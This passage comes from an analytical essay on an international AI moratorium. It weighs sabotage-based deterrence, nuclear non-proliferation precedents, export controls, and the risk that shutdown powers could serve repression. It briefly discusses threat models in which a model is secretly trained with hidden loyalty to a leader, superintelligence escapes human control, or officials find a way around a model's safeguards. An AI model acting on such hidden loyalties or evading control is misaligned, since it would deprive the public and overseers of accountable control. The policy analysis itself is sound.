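If success is worth 100 times what a state spends on the attempt, sabotage deters the state only if it works more than 99% of the time. Threatening the state's other assets, which Hendrycks and colleagues also mention, would give it more to lose by trying but would make a wider war more likely. Sabotage could still delay a project it failed to deter.

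Each side also has to see what the other is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, agrees that such a standoff may be the default, but says it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it. Large data centres are easy to see, but it is hard to detect a discovery that makes their chips ten times as useful. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a single unknown flaw in a phone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They add that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules.

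Governments would also have to know which projects would provoke an attack. In a nuclear standoff, a missile launch is a clear trigger, but AI improves in many small steps, none of which is obviously worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make their escalation ladders clear and to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They do not say exactly where to draw the line, so a government might attack a harmless project or let a dangerous one go too far.

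The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* prefers deterrence to a race, but warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. The standoff would then depend on threats to fire missiles at a nuclear-armed rival, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that missiles are probably unnecessary, and recommend developing more kinds of cyberattack and building data centres far from cities. Remote sites would reduce deaths, but a government could still treat a missile strike as an act of war.

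Cyberattacks might not work either. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed thousands more. A similar American attempt against North Korea reportedly failed because the attackers could not reach its isolated machines.

MAIM and a moratorium could strengthen each other. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss voluntary moratoria because armies want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and because states will break treaties backed by neither verification nor the threat of force. The MIRI draft is meant to provide both. A treaty could in turn give MAIM the clear threshold it lacks, such as a compute limit, and inspections would give each side better evidence than spying alone.

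But the threat of sabotage also gives governments a reason to hide their clusters. The draft requires each party to register the location of its large clusters, and Scher and colleagues say that gathering chips together makes them easier to disable. A government that feared an attack would see the register as a list of targets.

### The non-proliferation bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the best test of these ideas, because states have tried inspections, sanctions and force to uphold it. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

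The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. The limited spread of these weapons is good evidence that most states will accept a restraint that a few others do not share, provided that they get something in return and trust that their neighbours are complying. Alliances also helped limit the spread.

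The MIRI draft offers a bargain similar to the NPT's, with AI chips in place of reactors. Members could own, buy and make the chips under supervision, while outsiders could not. However, the NPT survived four more states acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside their agreement would be about as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

### North Korea

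North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and the next year they asked to inspect two undeclared sites, partly because of American satellite images. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspections worked well at finding signs of a violation, but North Korea still kept inspectors out of the two sites.

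The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in and around Seoul. The two countries instead agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years but collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December.

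North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years to respond, probably far longer than they would have against an AI project. They still failed because they had no response they were willing to use. War was too dangerous, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

After North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council imposed sanctions and later made them much tighter. The sanctions hurt the country's economy but did not stop five more tests. In 2024 Russia, by then receiving North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Sanctions that need the continuing support of several great powers can weaken whenever one of them wants something from the target.

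Scher and colleagues cite this case to explain why a country leaving their agreement would have to give up its large clusters first. That rule would prevent a state from using its membership to buy chips and then leaving with them. But a state determined to leave might also refuse to hand over the chips, and the other members would again have to choose between sanctions and force.

### Iran

Iran is still a member of the NPT and says that its nuclear programme is peaceful. In a 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. These steps lengthened its breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium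 for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions.

The negotiators also ensured that a veto could not block the return of sanctions. If a party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. Chips that stop working unless their licences are renewed would apply the same principle to AI, since the restriction would take effect unless someone acted to prevent it.

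Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but in May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and reimposed American sanctions. The other parties could not stop or punish the United States. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2024 American officials estimated its breakout time at one or two weeks. The offer to lift sanctions had helped persuade Iran to accept limits, but Iran had little reason to keep to them once it faced sanctions anyway.

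On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June. About 42 kilograms of this would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so Iran had enough for about ten.

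In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran using a procedure from the 2015 nuclear deal that Russia and China could not veto. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as having no legal basis, and the procedure could not make Russia and China cooperate.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers again hit nuclear sites, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June the American and Iranian presidents signed an interim memorandum. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a draft under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Analysts quoted in Hussain's *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (2026) saw a return to the familiar exchange of nuclear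 limits for sanctions relief.

The memorandum assigned the IAEA to supervise this work. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that inspections were "going to happen", according to *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026). On 19 November inspectors still had no access to the sites bombed in 2025, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

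By then the IAEA had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for about 18 months and could not rule out that Iran had diverted it. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) adds that inspectors had worked only at the Bushehr power station since February. The IAEA's board had reported Iran to the Security Council in September. Russia and China, which can both veto Council resolutions, joined Iran in arguing that full inspections should wait until Iran had credible guarantees against further attack.

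Iran's mission in Vienna complains that it has no assurance that information given to inspectors will stay out of military planning. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, says that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The United States and its European allies reply that a country cannot suspend inspections on its own and that Grossi sees no technical obstacle. Iran may be using the attacks as an excuse, but its fear is reasonable, since anyone planning another strike would want to know where the uranium is.

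Force did have some effect. Yamaguchi and Gambrell report that both Iran and the IAEA said in June 2026 that Iran was not enriching uranium. But outsiders now know less about Iran's existing stock than they did before the bombing. Iran sent enriched uranium abroad after the 2015 agreement, but its security chief has refused to do so under any deal with the United States (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

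An attack on an AI project would probably have a similar result. Missiles could destroy a data centre and stop the training there, but they could not destroy the knowledge of the people who built the model or copies of it stored elsewhere. Those copies would be much easier to move and hide than 440 kilograms of uranium. After the attack, the country might also refuse to admit inspectors.

### Countries outside the agreement

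A moratorium could also fail if a company moved to a country that had not joined. The MIRI draft addresses this risk partly by holding each party responsible for work done in its territory. If a company in one country hired a researcher in a second to use chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop their part of the work.

Export controls would be the coalition's main tool against outsiders. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's first nuclear test in 1974, restricts exports that countries could use to make weapons. The draft would similarly bar parties from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties in nearly all cases. It would also require authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology. Phones, laptops and many cars contain such chips, so the coalition could threaten a reluctant country's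 whole economy. As with the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade in CFCs, the pressure would grow as more countries joined.

The coalition would need to include nearly every important supplier. The United States and China would not be enough, because several essential suppliers are in the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Including Taiwan would be especially difficult because China claims it and would object to its joining as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan does not belong to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

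Export controls work slowly on a country that already has chips. If a fifth of its chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have about a third after five years. If algorithms meanwhile became three times as efficient each year, that third would do the work of about 80 times the original stock:

0.8^5 × 3^5 ≈ 80

Export controls would have to come with a research ban that outsiders could not easily escape. Otherwise, the coalition would eventually have to use other means against a determined outsider. The controls would work much better on countries that start with few chips, which is most countries.

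Outsiders could still rent chips located in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues say that members could cut off this access too. But keeping it would give businesses in non-member countries a lawful way to use AI and give their governments less reason to build a rival supply of chips.

### Fairness between states

Countries without frontier developers could fairly complain that a moratorium would freeze the current ranking of states. The United States and China would keep the best existing models and most of the chips, while countries hoping to catch up would have to stop trying.

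The MIRI draft would also give the United States and China powers that no other country would have. They would control the Executive Council, and either could block all but the smallest training runs at an Indian university, for example, while India could not block any of theirs. The technical body would pass all its information to the American and Chinese governments, but not to other members.

India called a similar division in the NPT "nuclear apartheid" and refused to join the treaty. It tested more nuclear weapons in 1998, and ten years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from rules that had blocked most nuclear trade. The exemption brought more of India's civilian reactors under inspection, but it also rewarded India for staying out of the treaty, and members that had given up nuclear weapons could reasonably resent that.

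Scher and colleagues could reply that their agreement treats states more equally than the NPT in one important way, because it would ban everyone from building superintelligence. The NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and those countries have not kept their disarmament commitments very well. A moratorium might also help poorer countries, because continued development could greatly widen the gap between them and the leaders.

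That argument will not persuade a government worried about access to AI now. Chatham House finds that many developing countries care more about getting computing power and training data than about writing rules, and that fear of being left behind has made middle powers less willing to regulate strictly. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers members security and access to AI infrastructure but does not specify how much computing power each country would get. A guaranteed share of chips, a price for using existing models and a vote on changes to the limits would give those countries stronger reasons to join. The United States and China would find the vote the hardest of these to accept, because it would let other governments help decide when the two countries could start training again.

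## How the power to stop AI could serve repression

A government that can stop a hidden training run may also be able to stop a newspaper or an opposition party from using AI. The main political objection to a coordinated moratorium starts from this overlap:

1. A moratorium needs shutdown capacity, the ability to stop AI training or switch off services in use.
2. Shutdown capacity includes surveillance, licensing and means of disabling chips.
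3. Governments keep such powers after the original need has passed, and put them to new uses.
4. A moratorium therefore raises the risk of authoritarian rule.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that authoritarian rule would be less likely without a moratorium. Supporters of a moratorium mostly dispute it.

The objection combines three dangers:

- **Domestic repression.** A government uses the controls against its own critics.
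- **Exempt security services.** A state stops private developers but lets its army and intelligence agencies continue.
- **Unaccountable control.** A global authority or a few companies decide who may build AI, and nobody can remove them.

Reducing one danger can increase another. For example, moving an off switch for AI from a national government to an international body would protect the country's opposition from that government, but would give the international body power over many countries.

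### Bostrom and Caplan

Nick Bostrom links dangerous technology to surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a source of electricity. The police would then have to stop almost everyone who tried.

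Bostrom concludes that general protection against black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but observes what such protection would require. He also accepts that these powers could lead to catastrophe if a tyrant held them.

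The economist Bryan Caplan examined that possibility in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes softened or fell partly because leaders died and less committed successors took over, and partly because people could see that freer countries were richer. Under a totalitarian world government, people would have no freer countries to compare with their own. He gave a 5% chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate rose to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and dropped to 0.1% if the number did not fall. These figures are guesses, but they show how strongly he believes that rival countries limit tyranny. By his reasoning, a single authority over every country would be much more dangerous than inspections shared between rivals.

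### How much surveillance a moratorium needs

A moratorium does not always need shutdown capacity. Biologists stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 without inspectors, but the United States and China would want much stronger assurance from each other. How much surveillance they needed would depend mainly on how low they set the compute threshold and whether they also banned research.

Better algorithms could eventually extend the surveillance to private homes. A home computer with a tenth of an H100's capacity can do about 10^20 FLOP in a month. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take that little after

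ln(10^24 / 10^20) / ln 3 ≈ 8.4 years

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues anticipate this problem. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider such monitoring morally undesirable anyway, which they give as a reason to restrict research. If a ban slowed progress to 12% a year, as one guess in the previous discussion of research limits implies, the same fall would take about 84 years. The ban would therefore involve close scrutiny of perhaps tens of thousands of researchers now to avoid surveillance of nearly everyone later. If it slowed progress much less, a long moratorium could lead to both the scrutiny of researchers and the wider surveillance.

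Scher and colleagues also point out that many of the powers a moratorium would need already exist. The US government conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. A moratorium would therefore not require wholly new kinds of authority. The worry about misuse remains, since governments have misused some of their existing powers too.

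### Internet shutdowns

Internet shutdowns are the best-documented case of governments cutting off a digital service that people rely on. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that the digital rights group Access Now and its partners recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. The table lists four of the triggers, and a single shutdown can have several.

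| Trigger | Shutdowns | Countries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 125 | 14 | Myanmar's military cut phone and internet services in one township while bombing nearby towns |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 | Togo slowed the internet from 9 am to midnight every day for two months |
| Elections | 12 | 8 | Tanzania imposed a five-day national blackout |
| School exams | 11 | 6 | Iraq interrupted the internet nationwide 36 times |

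Governments acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests. When they did, they usually cited national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. Russia's government justified its shutdowns as a defence against drones, but Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* notes that many happened in places without drone attacks. In Afghanistan the Taliban cut off more than 43 million people to curb "immorality", according to the Indian news site The Wire.

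Governments continued to shut down the internet in 2026. In January, Iran imposed one of its longest and most complete blackouts during mass protests. By 12 February, monitors had confirmed 7,002 killings and were examining more than 11,730 other cases. Uganda cut internet access and blocked social media during its January election, and its president won a seventh term amid reports of fraud.

These figures are good evidence that many governments will use such a power once they have it, and that their stated reasons are a poor guide to their motives. They are weaker evidence of how often a government with the power will abuse it, because nobody counts the times governments considered a shutdown and decided against it. The total also includes blocks on single platforms such as Telegram. Some of the rise since 2016 may reflect better reporting, because the coalition that collects the cases has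 grown from about 70 organisations to more than 366.

Democracies also shut down the internet. India imposed 65 shutdowns in 2025, more than any other government except perhaps Myanmar's military, which imposed 76 of the 95 that affected that country. *Strategic disruptions* (Miner, 2025) compared shutdowns within India and found a pattern consistent with targeting political opponents, although officials claimed they were responding impartially to security threats. Comparing places within one country removes many differences in national law and politics. But India is unusually prone to shutdowns, so other democracies might behave better.

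In *Pulling the plug*, the political scientist Anita Gohdes (2015) analysed daily records of killings by the Syrian government during the civil war and found significantly more killings during national internet blackouts. The increase was greatest where government forces were fighting armed opposition groups.

One possible explanation was that the government wanted to hide atrocities. To test it, Gohdes estimated how many deaths had gone unrecorded before and during blackouts. Researchers can make such estimates by comparing overlapping lists of victims. Suppose that one group lists 100 deaths, another lists 80, and 40 names appear on both. The second group has found 40% of the deaths on the first list. If it found the same share of all deaths, the total is about

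80 / 0.4 = 200

Gohdes found no sign that blackouts led to more unrecorded deaths. She concludes that the blackouts were part of military operations, because they made it harder for opponents to coordinate. The Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone* reports that fighting also rose significantly on the day before a blackout. That timing fits a planned operation and makes it less likely that the blackouts alone caused the killing.

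Leaving a service running can also help a repressive government. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) compares regions of Syria and argues that internet access lets a government gather intelligence and choose its targets, while restrictions are associated with more indiscriminate violence. A government might similarly leave its opponents' AI services on to read what they type.

Syria is a single country at war, so its experience may not generalise. The internet is also more useful than AI for organising a crowd, so cutting off chatbots alone would probably do less to stop a protest than cutting off messaging, at least until people relied on AI agents to communicate for them.

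### Emergency powers

Research on states of emergency addresses more directly whether temporary powers damage democracy. *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the usual chance of erosion were 4% a year, it would be 7% during an emergency. But the crisis itself may cause some of the erosion, and a leader who already plans to weaken democracy has a reason to declare an emergency.

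Natural disasters offer a cleaner test because governments don't choose when they happen. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that more people die in disasters of similar severity in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency power. They suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to extend their power. However, countries with powerful executives differ from others in many ways that could also explain the deaths, and an AI moratorium might last decades, much longer than a natural disaster.

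Neither study measures how long powers last after an emergency, and the evidence from individual cases is mixed. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979. The hostages came home in 1981, but later presidents have kept renewing the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and within weeks the authorities used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest. By the time the emergency ended in 2017, parliament had put several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. Hungary's government ended its Covid state of danger in 2022, but by then it had declared another because of the war in Ukraine.

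Other governments have given up emergency powers. Most countries lifted their Covid emergencies within about three years. Britain introduced a national register and identity cards when the Second World War began, and police were still demanding the cards in 1950, when a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his. The judges upheld his conviction but criticised the use of a wartime law for routine policing, and the government abolished the cards in 1952. The register had lasted almost seven years after the war and been used for more than its original purpose, but a free country was still able to abolish it.

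So the third premise is true often enough to matter, but not always. Some features of an AI moratorium could make its powers harder to remove. It would need permanent inspectors, who would have an interest in keeping their jobs. It might also need devices fitted to millions of chips, and the devices would still work after a parliament repealed the law.

### An American order to cut off two models

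The closest real case of a state cutting off AI already in use came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to make sure it complied.

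The US government's order cited national security powers but gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic argued that this did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that view, and the government may have had information it did not share.

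The Commerce Department dropped its export controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access to the model returned on 1 July.

Nothing in this account suggests that officials wanted to silence anyone. But they needed only a letter to one company, not a chip registry or remote switch. Much of the power to shut down commercial AI services therefore already exists, and a moratorium would add less to it than the repression argument implies. A moratorium would add more to government power over the computing clusters that newspapers, universities and smaller companies run for themselves.

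The order also supports the claim that governments extend powers beyond their original purpose. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the use of export controls. Governments introduced those controls to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreigners, but here they led to Americans losing a service at home. The government also obtained security commitments from the company while its product was off the market. A less scrupulous government could ask for favourable treatment or information about users instead.

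Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that many governments outside the United States and China had contacted the company because they were worried about their access to AI (Riehl (2026), in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). The worry is reasonable, although Cohere benefits from it because it sells itself as an alternative to American providers.

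### An election

A thought experiment helps to show which controls a repressive government would find most useful. Suppose that a governing party expects to lose an election in six weeks:

- The main opposition party uses a commercial chatbot to translate leaflets and answer voters' questions.
- A newspaper runs a model on 64 rented H100s to search leaked government files.
- A university group plans to train a model to detect fraud in the vote count. The training takes 10^23 FLOP, or 29 days on 100 H100s.
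- Volunteers run a small downloaded model on their laptops.

In the first case, the government has only a registry of large clusters. Officials can look up who owns the chips that the newspaper rents and where they are, but not what they are being used for. If the moratorium requires approval for medium-sized training runs, officials can also delay the university's application until after the election. To cut off the newspaper or the chatbot, they must send police or order the owner to do it. The owner can go to court, staff can refuse, and voters can see what is happening. A determined government could do all this without a registry, though finding the chips would take longer.

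If data centres also contain monitors that measure only electricity use, the government learns little more than whether chips are training a model or running one. If the monitors record code and conversations, it can read the opposition's plans and perhaps identify the source of the leak. The government can also claim that the newspaper's chips are doing prohibited training. The MIRI draft requires owners to turn off chips that inspectors cannot clear, so an official could shut down the newspaper's system simply by not clearing it. The newspaper might need more than six weeks to prove the accusation false.

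Finally, a government with remote control over all AI chips could stop a university's training run and turn off a newspaper's cluster within seconds, while keeping its own campaign's AI services running. An internet blackout also hurts banks, businesses and the government's supporters, so selective control would do the government less harm. It would also need the cooperation of far fewer people. In June 1975, as Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency in India, it stopped many Delhi newspapers from printing by cutting off their electricity. With remote control over chips, a few officials could do something similar to one publication without affecting its neighbours. They might not have to switch anything off, because a hospital or bank that depends on AI would take the threat seriously.

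| Power | Stopping new training | Cutting off services in use | Learning about opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of large clusters | Refusing approval, or sending police | Sending police, or ordering the owner to act | Location and owner of chips |
| Monitors in data centres | Finding unapproved runs, which someone must then stop | Alleging a violation and ordering the chips off | Very little from power readings; a great deal from logs |
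| Remote control over all AI chips | Immediate | Immediate and selective | Nothing without monitors |

None of the three would reach the volunteers' laptops unless the government also controlled consumer chips, which it might try to do. When people turned to satellite internet to escape shutdowns, governments and armed forces cut it 14 times in 2025, up from four the year before.

Stopping new training would help this government much less than cutting off existing services. The opposition could adapt a model with 8 billion parameters to 100 million tokens of its own material using

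6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP

One H100 could do this in a little over three hours, and no proposed moratorium would prohibit it. A training limit that left inference alone would therefore give a repressive government little it could use within six weeks. But once existing models can do AI research, as they increasingly can, a moratorium has to limit inference too, which makes the controls more useful for repression as well as more necessary for safety.

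### Exempt security services

A state might also impose a moratorium on private developers and exempt its own security services. Existing AI law makes this likely. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

An exemption for a state agency would widen the gap in AI capability between the state and its citizens. If public models stayed frozen while the agency made its algorithms three times as efficient each year, after three years it would get 27 times as much out of the same chips. Journalists and courts trying to understand what the agency was doing would have only the old models to help them.

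Foreign inspectors would be a good check on this. China would care far more about a cluster at the Pentagon than about one at a start-up, and the United States would likewise care most about clusters run by the Chinese army. An agreement with real inspections might therefore restrain security services better than domestic law does. But two governments that want to protect military secrets could agree not to inspect each other's closed sites, and a purely national moratorium would have no foreign inspectors.

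### Companies and global authorities

In 2026, the most public complaints about who would control a slowdown concerned AI companies. On 13 September, soon after Amodei called for pacing, Cohere published *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay by its chief executive, Aidan Gomez. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few leading American companies setting both the safety standards and the speed of progress for everyone, which he calls a cartel. The Canadian Press also covered his objection in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

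His main precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms whose ratings would count under its rules, and published no criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three recognised firms, and the companies whose bonds they graded paid them. The three then gave their highest rating to mortgage securities that helped cause the financial crisis of 2008.

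That history supports Gomez's fear that official approval can shut out competitors. It is less useful as a warning about excessive restraint, because the rating firms failed by being too lenient. Cohere also competes with the leading laboratories and would gain if customers trusted them less. Not all of those laboratories want to "bend competition rules", in Gomez's phrase. ABC News reports that Altman thought OpenAI could start to address AI safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption.

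Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. His most specific criticism concerns the pay of embedded evaluators, who lack the legal backing of bank supervisors. If they earn much less than the company's staff, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people invested in the company's success. He compares the likely result to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's failure to expose fraud at the energy company Enron.

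Gomez and Karpf object more to private control than to restraint. Karpf proposes stronger public regulation. This would make the companies more accountable, but it would also give the government more power over AI, which will not reassure people who fear the state more than the companies.

An international authority raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Carlsmith thinks restraint is especially likely to concentrate power if an international body has to approve new development as well as enforce a halt. Inspectors can enforce a simple halt without learning how the best models work, but a body that decides which new models are safe may have to see each country's algorithms. A joint project would bring much of the world's advanced AI development into one organisation. The danger of unaccountable control may therefore be greatest when a moratorium ends and its managers choose who can resume.

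Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each block the other, so it would not create the kind of world government that Caplan feared. That protects the governments from each other but does little for their citizens, since neither government has much reason to defend the other's dissidents.

### The danger of not stopping

Supporters of a moratorium reply that AI development may itself lead to tyranny. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials, engineers and many others to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners failed to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

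If AI systems could do that work, a leader might no longer need people's consent. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which this could happen:

- A head of state or a company executive could replace soldiers and staff with AI systems loyal to that person.
- Someone could secretly train such loyalty into a model, and other institutions could then adopt it without noticing.
- A small group could get exclusive access to the best AI and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

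Scher and colleagues make a similar argument. They admit that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. But they think the present path is much more dangerous, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They argue that a moratorium would give societies time to build institutions to govern it.

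This argument is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice for liberty, but it depends on one developer getting far ahead. If several companies and countries stayed within months of one another, as they have so far, no small group would have exclusive access for long. The fear of a single ruler would be much more realistic if recursive self-improvement turned a short lead into an enormous one.

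The coup argument also depends on whether developers can control what they build. A superintelligence would make its owner a dictator only if it obeyed its owner. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape human control should fear extinction more than a coup, and the risk of extinction is MIRI's main reason for wanting a moratorium. The coup argument matters most to people who are optimistic about alignment, and they have the least reason to want a halt on safety grounds.

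A moratorium on training would do little about mass surveillance with existing models. Suppose that a country's 50 million adults each write 1,000 tokens of messages a day. A model with 10 billion parameters could read all of them using

2 × 10^10 × (5 × 10^7 × 1,000) = 10^21 FLOP a day

About 29 H100s would be enough. No agreement that lets people keep using current AI could stop a government from doing this, and a government that runs the inspections would find it especially easy to hide.

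Whether a moratorium would lower the overall risk of tyranny can be expressed in a simple model. Let a be the chance of lasting authoritarian rule through AI if there is no moratorium, and b the chance that the moratorium's own controls produce it. Let r be the share of the original risk that remains anyway, because of existing models, exempt agencies or later development. A moratorium lowers the risk if

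b + (1 − b) × r × a < a

If a is 10% and a moratorium halves the danger, b has to be below about 5.3%. If a is only 2%, b has to be below about 1%. If security services carry on as before and r stays at 100%, any risk from the controls raises the overall risk. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so Scher and colleagues' judgement that their plan is less dangerous is plausible but unproven. The model also leaves out extinction. Someone who thinks a moratorium would greatly reduce that risk might accept a somewhat higher chance of tyranny.

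Whether a moratorium raises or lowers the risk of tyranny could depend on its length. If the controls carried a 0.5% chance each year of leading to lasting authoritarian rule, the cumulative risk would be about 2.5% over five years and 14% over thirty. With a at 10% and r at 50%, a five-year moratorium would reduce the risk of tyranny and a thirty-year one would increase it. The longer moratorium could still be better if societies used the time to build institutions that made both later AI and the controls less dangerous.

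## Safeguards against abuse of shutdown powers

The risk that a moratorium's controls will produce tyranny depends partly on their design. Governments can narrow the powers, make them expire, share control of them, limit what inspectors learn, and let courts and the public challenge their use. Most of these safeguards also help anyone violating the moratorium, usually by giving them time or somewhere to hide.

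### Limits of scope

The simplest protection is to leave out powers that the moratorium does not need. A narrow law would let officials stop new training above a compute threshold on large clusters, but give them no authority over ordinary inference or personal devices. In the election example, the government would have no legal power over the opposition's chatbot, the newspaper's search tool or the volunteers' laptops. The university's training run of 10^23 FLOP would still need approval under the MIRI draft, but not under a threshold of 10^25. A higher threshold leaves less to officials' discretion, but it also permits more dangerous training.

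A legal limit protects people only while the government obeys the law, so it helps to build some limits into the equipment. Slow links between groups of chips obstruct large training runs but cannot turn off a chatbot. Scher and Thiergart also list chips that can run models but not train them among the technologies that engineers would have to start developing early. A government that controlled only equipment of this kind could not use it to shut down AI services.

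A narrow shutdown power could miss some AI research, because existing models can increasingly do that research through inference. A cap on the computing that developers use for their own research would intrude less than a general power over inference. But inspectors would need customer records to catch a developer posing as its own customer, and a repressive government would also want those records.

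Applying a moratorium equally to military and intelligence projects would keep a state from freezing civilian AI while its own agencies moved ahead. Arms control offers a way to inspect these projects without exposing everything about them. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Inspectors could count the chips in a military data centre and measure its electricity use without seeing any code. Some governments might refuse to join on these terms. An agreement that exempted security services would be easier to sign, but it would leave out the projects that rival governments fear most.

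### Expiry and renewal

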